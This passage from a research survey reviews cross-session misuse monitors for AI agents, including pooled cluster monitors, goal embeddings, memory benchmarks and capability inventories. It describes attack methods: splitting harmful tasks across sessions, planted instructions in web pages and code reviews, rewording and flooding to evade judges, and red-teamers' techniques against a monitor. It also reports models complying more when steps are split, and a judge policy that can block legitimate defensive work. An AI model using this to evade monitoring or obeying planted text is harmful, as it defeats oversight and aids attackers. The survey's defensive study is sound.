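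The result includes E, whose timing never matched anyone else's, because the score ignores time. The method can therefore still catch attackers who stagger their actions, but genuine fans with the same tastes can also form dense groups. On a 2009 snapshot of Twitter with 1.47 billion follow links, the algorithm found a block of 4,031 by 4,313 accounts with 68% of all possible links present, a density that fans alone would be unlikely to produce. Most of the accounts had posted tweets showing that they used follower-buying services, compared with almost none in two control groups.

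### Stolen cards and split deposits

Banks have an advantage that Facebook lacked, because customers complain when money disappears. Suppose thieves copy cards at one shop and spend with them elsewhere. Investigators can identify the shop by comparing the copied cards' earlier purchases, even though no single fraudulent purchase would reveal it. They call the shop the common point of purchase.

For example, a bank with a million cards might receive 200 fraud reports. A supermarket appears in the recent history of 120 of the 200 cards, but 60% of the bank's other customers shop there too, so chance would explain all 120. A petrol station appears in only 30 histories, but just 0.5% of all cards have been used there, so chance would explain about one. The petrol station is almost certainly where the card details were stolen. The bank can replace or watch all 5,000 cards used there, although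 only 30 of their owners have reported fraud.

In card testing, thieves with a list of stolen numbers try small purchases to learn which cards still work. Each card may show only a single one-dollar charge, so the attack is easier to see in the shop's records, as a burst of unfamiliar cards, many of them declined. Testers respond by hiding among the sales of very large businesses. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, reported in May 2025 that a new model that judges sequences of transactions together had raised its detection of card-testing attacks on large customers from 59% to 97%. Stripe's announcement gave no false positive rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from judging transactions together and how much from a lower threshold for flagging attacks.

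US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some people with cash to hide split it into smaller deposits. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime even if the money is legal. Banks must add up each person's cash deposits over a business day, so three deposits of $4,000 at different branches count as $12,000 and must be reported. Someone who deposits $9,000 on each of five days stays under the daily limit, so banks also look for patterns over longer periods.

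Splitting a large deposit into smaller ones is the closest financial parallel to dividing a harmful task among sessions. Banks catch it by adding up each customer's deposits, which works because they have to verify who their customers are. This works less well when the depositor recruits friends or uses several banks, and attempts by banks to monitor customers jointly have run into legal trouble.

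### Missing labels and cheap rewording

AI companies rarely receive anything like a chargeback or a spam complaint. The victim of a phishing email usually doesn't know that a language model wrote it, let alone whose account requested it. Facebook also lacked labeled examples of abuse, but it built useful detectors because looking for lockstep behavior or unusual density doesn't require examples of known fraud. An operator without labels can inspect a sample of alarms to see how many are real, as Facebook did. It usually can't measure recall, the share of attacks it catches, which was also unknown in Javed and Paxson's study.

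Tracing a common point of purchase needs only a few labels, and it probably transfers well to planted instructions. Suppose 30 people report that their coding agents bought something they never asked for. The AI company could compare the web pages those agents read with the pages other agents read. A page like the fake documentation that Zscaler found would stand out just as the petrol station did, and the company could warn everyone else whose agent had read it. The method is less useful against a hostile user, who won't report the misuse.

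*A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts other signals from payment fraud to agents. Its detector checks for bursts of risky tool calls, unfamiliar email recipients and steadily rising risk. These signals alone did nearly as well as the full set of 42. But the test used 12,000 synthetic interactions built from templates, and the signals closely match the attack patterns in those templates. The detector also works within one session, so the test doesn't show that the approach can connect several sessions.

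Rewording is a bigger problem for the older methods. A spammer in 2005 had to invent variations by hand or with crude software, while a language model can cheaply write a thousand versions of a message. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested how this affects detectors of coordinated accounts. It combined real posts from up to 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram with invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels written by a language model. In most versions of the test, each campaign channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and four that pushed the campaign's message.

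Each score below is the chance that a random campaign channel looks more suspicious than a random real one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector compares | Easy case | Score | Harder case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | All channels post the same text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
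| Word overlap | Reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Reworded posts of a vague rumour | 0.74–0.80 |

A detector of shared links worked perfectly, but only when the posts contained the same link. An attacker with a language model can make changes like this with almost no effort.

Comparing the meaning of messages worked much better. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A detector that compared embeddings scored 1.00 on every campaign with four messages a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. When each channel posted one vague message a day among ten ordinary ones, the score fell to between 0.87 and 0.94, and an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign.

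With its threshold lowered to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest of these campaigns, the detector also flagged about 17% of genuine channels. The errors were mainly among channels that naturally repeat each other. The detector flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, so the percentages are uncertain. An AI company would probably see similar errors with students, or with customers who use the same popular prompt template.

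Methods that ignore wording should be harder to evade. BotGraph linked accounts by their login addresses alone, and FRAUDAR can run on any set of links between accounts and objects. For AI agents, the objects might be a victim's web domain, a cryptocurrency wallet or a payment card. An attacker can keep rewording a request to scan a company's network, but the network still belongs to the same company. Timing may also remain useful over longer periods. The detector that failed in the Telegram test compared two-minute intervals, but posts spread over six hours would still fall within a one-week window like the one in Beutel and colleagues' example. A wider window also includes more coincidences, so the shared object must be one that few innocent users would choose.

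Exact fingerprints are still useful when the attacker can't or doesn't bother to vary the text. For example, every agent that reads a web page with a planted instruction sees the same words. Many users also paste the same prompt repeatedly, and counting those copies as DCC does takes little compute and needs no judge model.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts too. Every detector failed there, including the embedding detector, which scored only about 0.6 after finding similar campaigns perfectly among real posts. Campaign channels published more cover posts in the simulation, which explains some of the drop. The main cause was that the ordinary channels, all written by one model, were about 40 times more alike than real channels by the detector's measure. One model also writes the replies in every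 session of an AI company's records, so a monitor that compares those replies may find resemblances everywhere. It would probably do better to compare what users ask for and what the agents do.

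## Grouping related sessions in live traffic

A monitor needs a reason to group particular sessions before it can compare what users ask for and what their agents do. Linkage is evidence that different sessions or accounts belong to the same actor. It comes from both account records and the sessions themselves, and every kind has innocent explanations.

| Signal | Example of a link | Innocent explanation |
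|---|---|---|
| Payment | Two accounts use the same card | A company pays for its staff |
| Device | Two accounts log in from the same laptop | A family shares a computer |
| Network address | Two accounts use the same internet address | An office shares one connection |
| Timing | One account starts a request whenever another finishes | A company spreads a large job over several accounts |
| Content | Two sessions concern the same servers | Colleagues maintain those servers |
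| Style | Two prompts have the same odd phrasing | Both users copied a template |
| Tool-call order | Two agents use the same tools in the same order | Both are doing a routine job |

Anthropic used several of these signals to trace three distillation campaigns to the AI labs behind them. In one campaign, accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. In another, request metadata (technical details that accompany a prompt) matched the public profiles of senior staff at the lab. A more careful attacker would pay with different cards and hide such details. The operator would then have only the sessions' content, style and timing to link them.

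The content of a conversation can reveal who wrote it. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI company could recognise customers who switch to an anonymous service. It compared embeddings of new conversations with those of known users' older ones. At a threshold that wrongly matched 10% of strangers to a known user, the method recognised 50–75% of coding-agent users from at least one conversation, but at most about 10% of general chat users. The coding test was also easier, with about 30 known users to choose from, compared with 500 to 1,500 for chat. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their writers barely reduced recognition, which suggests that subject matter identifies people more than wording does.

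Writing style alone is less useful for grouping sessions. *PromptPrint* (2026) reports that users' styles differ clearly on average, but a style-based method matched a prompt to the right user only about 25% of the time. People write differently when they ask for code than when they ask a factual question.

### Splitting and merging

An operator that links sessions imperfectly can split one campaign into several groups or merge unrelated users into one. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, point out that splitting can let an attack pass, while merging can make harmless requests look harmful. Merging can also hide an attack because unrelated sessions add noise, as in the 36-session example.

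Two fractions measure these errors. Suppose a group contains four of one person's ten conversations and one conversation from a stranger. For each of the four, the first fraction is the share of the group that comes from the same author, 4/5, which falls when different people's conversations are merged. The second is the share of that author's conversations that are in the group, 4/10, which falls when one person's conversations are split up. Their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either fraction is low, is 0.53. Pham and colleagues grouped anonymous conversations by author, with no known users to match them to, and scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a measure of this type. Random grouping scored between 0.1 and 0.3.

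When a group combines innocent people with attackers, the innocent people may lose access to the service. Khilar gives the example of a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts and looks just like a distiller. A single account can also mix several people's work. Anthropic found a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so grouping sessions by account would have put both kinds of requests in the same group.

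### Comparing sessions in pairs

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, link sessions without using account records. They consider a company whose agents all send traffic through one gateway. The company's programming agent reads a code review in which an outsider has planted an instruction to steal a login key. Minutes later, reworded versions of the instruction reach the customer-support agent and the data-analysis agent. Each agent's monitor sees only one odd event.

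The gateway can compute three fingerprints for each session, each of them a list of numbers:

- Structure records which tools the agent called, in what order, whether each call succeeded, and what the agent tried after a failure.
- Timing records the number of calls, the length of the session, the gaps between calls and the amount of data in each.
- Style counts short runs of characters in the prompt, which pick up punctuation habits and favourite phrases.

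For each fingerprint, Park and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity of two sessions. It is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. The overall similarity is a weighted sum:

similarity = 0.6 × structure + 0 × timing + 0.4 × style

If two sessions score 0.7 on structure, 0.9 on timing and 0.5 on style, their overall similarity is (0.6 × 0.7) + (0 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.62. Park and colleagues chose the weights by trying every combination in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one whose clusters best matched the known campaigns. Weighting structure and style equally did about as well, so the exact split between them hardly matters.

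The measure of success was the AUC (area under the curve), also used in the Telegram test. Here it is the chance that a random pair of sessions from one campaign gets a higher similarity score than a random pair from two different campaigns. The combined score had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for structure alone, 0.71 for style and 0.56 for timing.

Existing monitors could not group related sessions. Matching sessions by how suspicious they looked scored at most 0.52, because two unrelated attacks can easily look equally suspicious. Judge models that read the sessions in batches of 50 also stayed near 0.5, because the batches separated sessions that belonged to the same campaign.

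Even with an AUC of 0.82, the similarity score is far from accurate enough to use as an alarm. The AUC compares campaign sessions only with each other, but the full test set had 2,000 sessions, of which 1,400 were harmless, 300 were isolated attacks and 300 belonged to campaigns. Of the two million possible pairs, 1,728 were true matches. Only two of the 20 most similar pairs were true matches, which is more than a hundred times better than chance but would still give an analyst 18 false leads. Park and colleagues recommend filtering the sessions first and using the similarity to rank the rest for human review, not to block anyone.

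The sessions were also synthetic, written by language models. Each invented attacker had an assigned style, which may have made the attackers easier to tell apart than real ones. To check this, Park and colleagues gave each attacker two styles and had several attackers share each style. They compared pairs from the same attacker in different styles with pairs from different attackers in the same style. The AUC fell to 0.60. Style alone scored 0.27, which is worse than guessing, while structure alone scored 0.69. The AUC also fell to 0.60 among campaigns with the same kind of goal, so much of the original signal probably came from the attackers' goals rather than their identities.

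In small controlled trials with real agent software, the AUC was between 0.66 and 0.71. The benchmark doesn't include real company traffic, where teams share habits and logs have gaps. It also doesn't include attackers who can see the similarity scores and adjust to them.

### Accounts that take turns

The fingerprint's measure of timing within each session received a weight of zero in a test where a program had generated the timing. Timing between accounts can be much more informative. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies distillation campaigns in which a few copies of a program share many accounts.

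Suppose eight copies share forty accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the whole answer, and then sends its next request from another account. The busy accounts keep changing, but there are nearly always about eight of them. Forty independent people who are each busy a fifth of the time also average eight, but their total often swings between about five and eleven. Khilar captures the difference with a ratio:

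R = variance of the number of busy accounts ÷ sum of the individual accounts' variances

Each independent person contributes a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. For forty people these variances sum to 6.4, which is also the variance of their total, so R is 1. For the shared accounts the total barely varies, so R is close to 0. The lockstep detectors used on Facebook looked for accounts that act at the same moment, whereas these accounts can be detected because they take turns.

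Khilar uses this ratio and related statistics to extend a list of suspect accounts. In the tests, another alarm had already identified a fifth of a campaign's accounts. Timing then ranked the remaining accounts above unrelated ones with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, for several common ways of dividing requests among accounts. One test hid the campaigns among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. The timing method would complement the content-based detector in Khilar's earlier work, which identified only 12–31% of a campaign's accounts.

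A search of the real traffic without any known suspects missed the planted pools that rotated through their accounts in a fixed order. An attacker can also avoid detection by tying each copy of the program to one account, although under tight usage limits this cut the campaign's output to between 55% and 61%. A legitimate company that spreads a job over several of its own accounts produces the same timing pattern as a campaign, so timing can show that accounts share machinery but not what they use it for.

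### Remembering the most suspicious requests

A million sessions form about 500 billion pairs, far too many to compare while customers wait. An operator could avoid comparing them all by keeping a separate record for each customer. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assuming that a provider can trace each request to a single user. Their benchmark, BSD (Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses), consists of hard questions that safety-trained models refuse and weaker models get wrong.

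If a monitor stores only a user's latest prompts, an attacker can easily push harmful prompts out of it by sending many harmless ones. The researchers therefore kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and gave them to a judge model. With the larger of two judges, the AUC for telling harmful users from harmless ones rose to 0.86, from 0.71 when the judge evaluated prompts individually. With the smaller judge, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The detector was still much less precise when users mixed in many harmless prompts.

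The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues keeps the short list of suspicious entries but attaches it to a cluster of similar requests, which can come from any account. For every new request, it works as follows:

1. A standard monitor scores the request, together with the conversation so far, from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers, e.
3. The system compares e with the centre of every existing cluster. To do this it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a higher number for closer meanings.
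4. If the best match reaches a threshold τ, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
5. The cluster stores the request with its score, discards exact copies and sorts its entries by suspicion.
6. If there is enough evidence, a judge model reads the request beside the cluster's most suspicious earlier entries and allows or refuses it. All other requests go straight through.

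Writing c for a cluster's centre, the routing rule in steps 3 and 4 is:

join the cluster with the largest e · c if that value is at least τ; otherwise open a new cluster

Either of two conditions can trigger the judge. The first is that the request's own score is high, though not high enough for an outright refusal. The second is that the cluster has built up evidence from several sessions, with its k highest scores adding up to more than a set total and at least k earlier entries exceeding a minimum score. Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore prompt a review that none would have prompted alone. Brown and colleagues tuned these thresholds on separate data.

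In an invented example, a user asks an agent to list the login pages on a company's servers and save them in a spreadsheet. The standard monitor scores the request 0.60, below the 0.70 that would trigger a review by itself. The request matches a cluster about website design at 0.35, one about database backups at 0.52 and one about server inventories at 0.88. The threshold τ is 0.80, so the request joins the server inventory cluster.

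That cluster already holds three entries from other accounts, with scores of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35. Suppose the rule for calling the judge requires three earlier entries above 0.30 and a total above 1.50 for the top three scores. Until now the total was 1.35, so the system did not call the judge. The new request scores 0.60, which raises the total to 0.60 + 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.60, and the system calls the judge. Four accounts have now made requests about the same company's servers, including one to test a list of passwords, so the judge refuses the new request. If the four requests had been routine audits of four different companies, the judge should have allowed the new one.

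The judge is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security competitions. But the instructions also describe the policy as deliberately cautious and warn that it can block legitimate defensive work.

Brown and colleagues give the cost of handling one request as:

cost = standard monitor + (d × M + M log M) + q × C

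Here d is the length of the embedding and M is the number of clusters. The term d × M is the work of comparing the request with the cluster centres, and M log M is the work of sorting the results. C is the computation used by a judge call, and q is 1 if the system calls the judge and 0 if not. With invented values of 1,000 for d and 5,000 for M, the comparisons take 5 million multiplications. Comparing the request with a million earlier transcripts would take a billion, and clustering all of them again would take about a million billion.

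In the tests, about 99% of traffic had negligible extra delay compared with the standard monitor, because those requests were only scored and compared with cluster centres. Long delays mainly affected the few requests that went to the judge.

### Results in simulated traffic

In each test attack, a coordinating model split a cybersecurity exercise into ordinary-looking engineering tasks and gave them to agents in separate conversations. Brown and colleagues hid 50 of these attacks among harmless conversations from public collections of coding-agent and web-agent runs. They used either 10 or 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation and repeated the test five times with different harmless samples. The standard and pooled monitors both used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, as the judge.

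| Harmless per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Pooled | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Pooled | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Pooled | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At 100 to 1, the pooled monitor catches about 11 percentage points more campaigns for the same number of false alarms. At 85% recall, it halves the number of false alarms. With only 50 attacks, however, the 11-point gain amounts to five or six more attacks caught.

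The false positive rate is a serious problem for a live service. At 4.30%, the monitor would refuse an innocent user at least once in 43,000 of every million harmless conversations. The stricter setting would still interrupt 14,700, and it misses a third of the campaigns. The test had one attack conversation for every 100 harmless ones. If a real service had only 100 attack conversations per million harmless ones, the monitor would refuse at least 430 innocent users for every attacker. An operator could check flagged conversations more closely instead of refusing them, but 43,000 checks per million conversations would also be expensive.

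Brown and colleagues say that the advantage over a standard monitor shrinks as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. Merging should have this effect, because a busier service puts more unrelated requests into every cluster. Their largest test had 27,200 harmless conversations, and a large AI company handles many times that number.

The pooled monitor also caught attacks earlier. Its measured delay was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor, which is the basis for the researchers' claim of detection about 30% sooner. However, a missed campaign counts as a delay of its full length, and the pooled monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns while the standard one caught 68.3%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from catching more campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner.

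The test may overstate how well the pooled monitor works, for two reasons. First, all the attack conversations came from one attack program and one model, while the harmless ones came from other sources, so the embeddings may have grouped the attacks partly by a shared format that real attacks might not have. Second, the harmless conversations probably included few from professional security testers, whose work looks most like an attack. However, gpt-4.1-mini is weak by the standards of late 2026, and a better judge might clear many of the innocent users.

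Because the monitor groups requests by meaning alone, it will put ten colleagues who maintain the same servers in one cluster, which is another case of benign coordination. The linkage signals that the monitor doesn't use could help here. If payment records show that all ten accounts belong to the company that owns the servers, the operator has a good reason to let the work continue.

### Grouping by goal instead of subject

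Ordinary embeddings place texts on similar subjects close together, but the parts of one plan can have different subjects. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model to group requests by goal instead. They used language models to break more than 8,600 harmful goals into innocent-looking questions. Training pulled the questions from one goal towards each other and towards the original goal, and pushed harmless questions away.

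TwinGate uses no account data. It blocks a request that is close enough to any earlier one in this trained space. Because many people ask the same harmless questions, a second, ordinary embedding model first checks whether a request nearly repeats an earlier one. If so, TwinGate reuses the decision it made for the earlier request.

In tests on goals that were not in the model's training data, TwinGate blocked at least one question for about 76% of harmful goals, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a stricter version of the test, the first block came at question 2.65 on average, so an attacker typically got one or two answers first.

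The 0.2% is a rate per request, not per conversation, so it isn't directly comparable to Brown and colleagues' 4.30%. A harmless conversation of 20 requests, each with an independent 0.2% chance of a false block, has about a 4% chance of at least one. The tests also used single questions instead of long agent runs. Sun and colleagues ran a harder test, in which harmless users asked for the same pieces as the attacker. Under strict limits on false blocks, adapted versions of TwinGate and of Brown and colleagues' monitor stopped no attacks.

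### Two months of deliberate attacks

Six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of Brown and colleagues' monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They had more help than most real attackers would, because a dashboard showed them each request's suspicion score and cluster, and they could wipe the monitor's memory.

Renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter an attack over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed review. Brown and colleagues responded by assigning each request to a set of related clusters, so that evidence in a neighbouring cluster still counts. This makes an attack less likely to be split up, but the wider search also brings in more unrelated requests.

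The exercise also showed that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In the final version, the monitor removes duplicates and shows the judge only the most suspicious entries. But the published algorithm has no rule for deleting old entries, so an innocent request with a high score could presumably stay on the list until more suspicious ones push it down.

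The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which participants split a task into steps within one conversation. It was less reliable when they planted fake approvals and other text to mislead the judge model.

Brown and colleagues had not expected the monitor to help against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse. To jailbreak the model, participants presented an attack as ordinary code review or debugging, without necessarily splitting it up. But they tended to reuse earlier attempts with small changes, even after switching accounts, so clustering gave the judge several variants at once.

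The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off, so the extra detection came from the monitor's memory of other sessions, not just from giving the judge more text. However, participants could work in isolated copies of that memory, where there was probably less unrelated traffic to obscure their attempts than on a public service.

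## Tracking what one user gathers across sessions

Clustering requests across accounts helps when an operator doesn't know who owns them. Even when the operator knows which sessions belong to one user, it has to decide how much of that user's history a judge model should read. A busy user of a coding agent can produce more text in a few months than a model can take in at once, and rereading everything after each new message would take a lot of compute.

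The operator also has to choose what to keep before knowing what will matter. A login page that an agent built in March looks like ordinary web design until June, when the same user asks for a password-reset email that links to it. Azarafrooz describes keeping a message as a bet that it will connect with another message that doesn't exist yet. Researchers have tried four ways of making that bet:

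| Memory | What the judge or detector uses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | Every message, in order | A few attack messages among many ordinary ones |
| Short list | The messages that looked most suspicious on arrival | Pieces that looked harmless on arrival |
| Inventory | The known attack components that the user has obtained | Attacks that nobody has listed |
| Lookup | A few past requests that seem to share the new request's goal | Related requests that the search fails to find |

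### Full logs and short lists

In April 2026 Azarafrooz published CSTM-Bench (Cross-Session Threat Memory Benchmark), a set of 54 invented histories. Each history belongs to an agent with a short written policy, such as a customer-support assistant that must never share credentials. Twenty-six contain an attack among ordinary sessions, and each attack is of a different type. Fourteen contain only routine work. The last 14 are harmless but resemble attacks. In some, a user makes a long series of routine approval requests and then adds one more. In others, two agents each receive half of an instruction.

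Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the histories in three ways. It read each session alone and flagged the history if any session broke the policy, it read the full log of user messages, and it read a short list of up to 50 messages. To build the short list, an embedding model measured how far each message was from examples of requests that fit the agent's policy. The list included only messages beyond a set distance, with the farthest first.

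Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to spot by having Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite the sessions that the per-session judge had flagged, with up to six attempts at each. The model could change the wording but had to keep the details that connect one session to another, such as web addresses and file paths. After the rewrites, the judge no longer flagged 90 of the 113 sessions.

| Judge reads | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | Routine histories flagged | Attack-like harmless histories flagged |
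|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Short list | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The judge missed half of the rewritten attacks even when it had the full log. The logs fit easily within the model's input limit, with the longest filling only 14.8% of it. In six of the rewritten attacks, the judge recognised a bad session when it read that session alone but not when it read the whole log. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, in which a few odd messages among many ordinary ones look like routine noise. (A log can also contain text written to mislead the judge, which is a separate problem.) *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in a test unrelated to misuse, where models had to track a changing state over 100 turns. With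 the full history, their accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns, while a verified summary of the state preserved it.

The short list did best on the rewritten attacks, but the test never filled its 50 places, because no attack history has more than 40 messages. The monitor therefore never had to drop one suspicious message to make room for another, so the improvement must come from something else. The filter removed ordinary messages, and the judge received the most unusual ones first, with a different prompt from the one used with the full log. Azarafrooz lists the effect of the prompt as an open question.

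The sample is also small. The short list caught seven rewritten attacks that the full log missed, and the full log caught one that the short list missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 7% of the time. The short list's false positive rate of 21.4% on the attack-like harmless histories comes from three histories out of 14, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 48%. Azarafrooz asks readers to treat all the numbers as directional, and notes that every judge and rewriter came from one company.

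### Magnet's inventory

A short list works only if the pieces of an attack look at least slightly suspicious when they arrive. Isak and Dressman argue that a patient attacker will ask for pieces that look harmless. Magnet, which they published in August 2026, therefore records what the user has obtained.

Experts first break each attack they worry about into components. Phishing, for example, might require a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a page. After each session, a language model reads the agent's outputs, but not the user's prompts, and answers yes or no for every component. Magnet stores the answers as a row of ones and zeros and combines the user's rows with a bitwise OR, so the user's inventory includes every component that got a yes in any session. When the inventory contains a set fraction of the components for any listed attack, Magnet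 flags the user.

Suppose an attack needs components A to E, and the operator sets the fraction at 80%:

| Session | A | B | C | D | E | Inventory afterwards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 20% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A, C | 40% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A, C, D | 60% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, B, C, D | 80%, flagged |

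The harmless session 2 and the second copy of A in session 3 change nothing. A thousand harmless sessions before session 5 would not have delayed the flag. A human reviewer can also clearly see that the user was flagged for having four of the five components.

An inventory that never deletes entries also keeps the false ones. If the language model wrongly records each component in 1% of harmless sessions, and the errors are independent, a given component has a 63% chance of entering an innocent user's inventory within 100 sessions. That user then has about a 40% chance of accumulating at least four of the five components. Isak and Dressman added extra harmless sessions only to attack histories, so their test doesn't measure this risk. Deleting old entries would protect heavy users, but a patient attacker could wait for earlier entries to be deleted before continuing.

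### Magnet's results

Isak and Dressman first measured how much an attacker gains by splitting up a task. They tested nine models on two tasks, building a phishing kit and making a petrol bomb. Each model attempted each task 20 times with each of three delivery methods, for a total of 1,080 runs. An attempt succeeded if its outputs earned at least half the points on a checklist.

| Delivery | Success rate |
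|---|---|
| All steps in one prompt | 18.7% |
| One step per turn in one conversation | 26% |
| One step per session | 37.4% |

The steps came with cover stories. In the petrol bomb task, one step was presented as science homework and another as work on a film prop. A model has much more reason to be suspicious if it sees both stories in one conversation than if it sees only one. The models refused less often as the steps were spread further apart, though splitting the steps made little difference with some models, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

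Isak and Dressman tested detection on 336 scenarios, half of them attacks. They compared Magnet with a per-session judge and with a list of the 20 messages that most resembled the listed attacks. Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. The counts below are those that fit the published percentages.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
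|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Short list | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Remembering earlier sessions clearly helped, since both detectors with a memory caught at least 46 more attacks than the per-session judge. The kind of memory mattered far less, as Magnet caught five more attacks than the short list.

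Isak and Dressman also tried to flood the 20-place short list. They copied the messages of one attack session many times to push other parts of the attack off the list, and measured recall on 100 attacks.

| Copies | Short list | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The short list's drop at 20 copies makes sense, because 20 copies can fill its 20 places. But the two detectors tied at five copies, and at 15 the short list was nine points ahead. Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 62% even though copies can't remove anything from an inventory, which shows how noisy the test is. If chance can produce swings of that size, the three-point recall gap in the main comparison means little. An operator could also fix much of the short list's weakness by discarding duplicates, at least until attackers started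 to reword them.

According to the paper's introduction, harmless sessions weaken the short list too. The paper's experiment doesn't support this, since all the detectors kept working fairly well as harmless sessions accumulated.

The test also favoured Magnet. It covered only two kinds of harm, and experts had broken both into components in advance. The harmless half combined ordinary ChatGPT conversations with failed attack attempts. Few ordinary conversations would produce several phishing components, but a web developer's might. Counting failed attempts as harmless suits a detector that looks for results, although an operator would probably want to know about those attempts.

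F1 also depends heavily on how common attacks are. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and Magnet keeps its recall of 75% and its false positive rate of 3.6% per case. Among 100,000 users, it would catch 75 of the 100 attackers and flag about 3,570 innocent people. Precision would be 2%, and F1 would fall from 84% to 4%. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason.

### Looking up requests by goal

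An operator could instead store every request and fetch only the relevant ones. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, trained a small embedding model to place requests with the same hidden goal close together, much as TwinGate does. A judge model then reads each new request alongside the stored requests closest to it. In one example, a user asks about ticket security features, printing images at home, photos for online listings, and resale sites. Together, the questions suggest that the user plans to sell fake concert tickets.

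The four judge models that Liao and colleagues tested recognised 39–54% of the requests that came from harmful goals when given one earlier request to read, and 59–77% when given five. When the researchers bypassed the search and supplied five requests that shared the goal, recall was still only 62–78%, and the largest judge did worst. The search was no longer the main obstacle at that point, because the judges often failed to infer the goal even from the right requests.

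The search can confuse requests that look alike but serve different goals. In a collection with 50,000 real user queries, the top result shared the new request's goal about 96% of the time. Adding five lookalikes for each test request cut this to 77%. In the hardest version of the test, the five embedding models put a correct match first for only 51–62% of requests that served harmful goals, compared with 88–96% for harmless ones. Searching one user's history would turn up far fewer lookalikes than searching everyone's, but it would miss any piece that the attacker requested from another account.

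### Intent or capability

Isak and Dressman want monitors to track capability because users can easily disguise their intent. Someone can call any request coursework, but a form that steals passwords still has to capture passwords. CSTM-Bench supports the claim that intent is easy to disguise. Rewording the attacks cut the number detected from the full log from 23 to 13, even though the web addresses and file paths stayed the same. Isak and Dressman didn't try Magnet on those attacks, so it is unknown whether an inventory would still have caught them after the rewording.

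Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, from October 2026, indirectly tests both what a monitor should remember and what it should judge. It varies how much of a conversation the monitor reads, and whether the monitor judges the intent of the requests or the agent's latest action. It can't test memory across sessions, because each of its about 6,200 synthetic transcripts is a single conversation. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful task into smaller requests, typically seven. In others, the agent reads a planted instruction.

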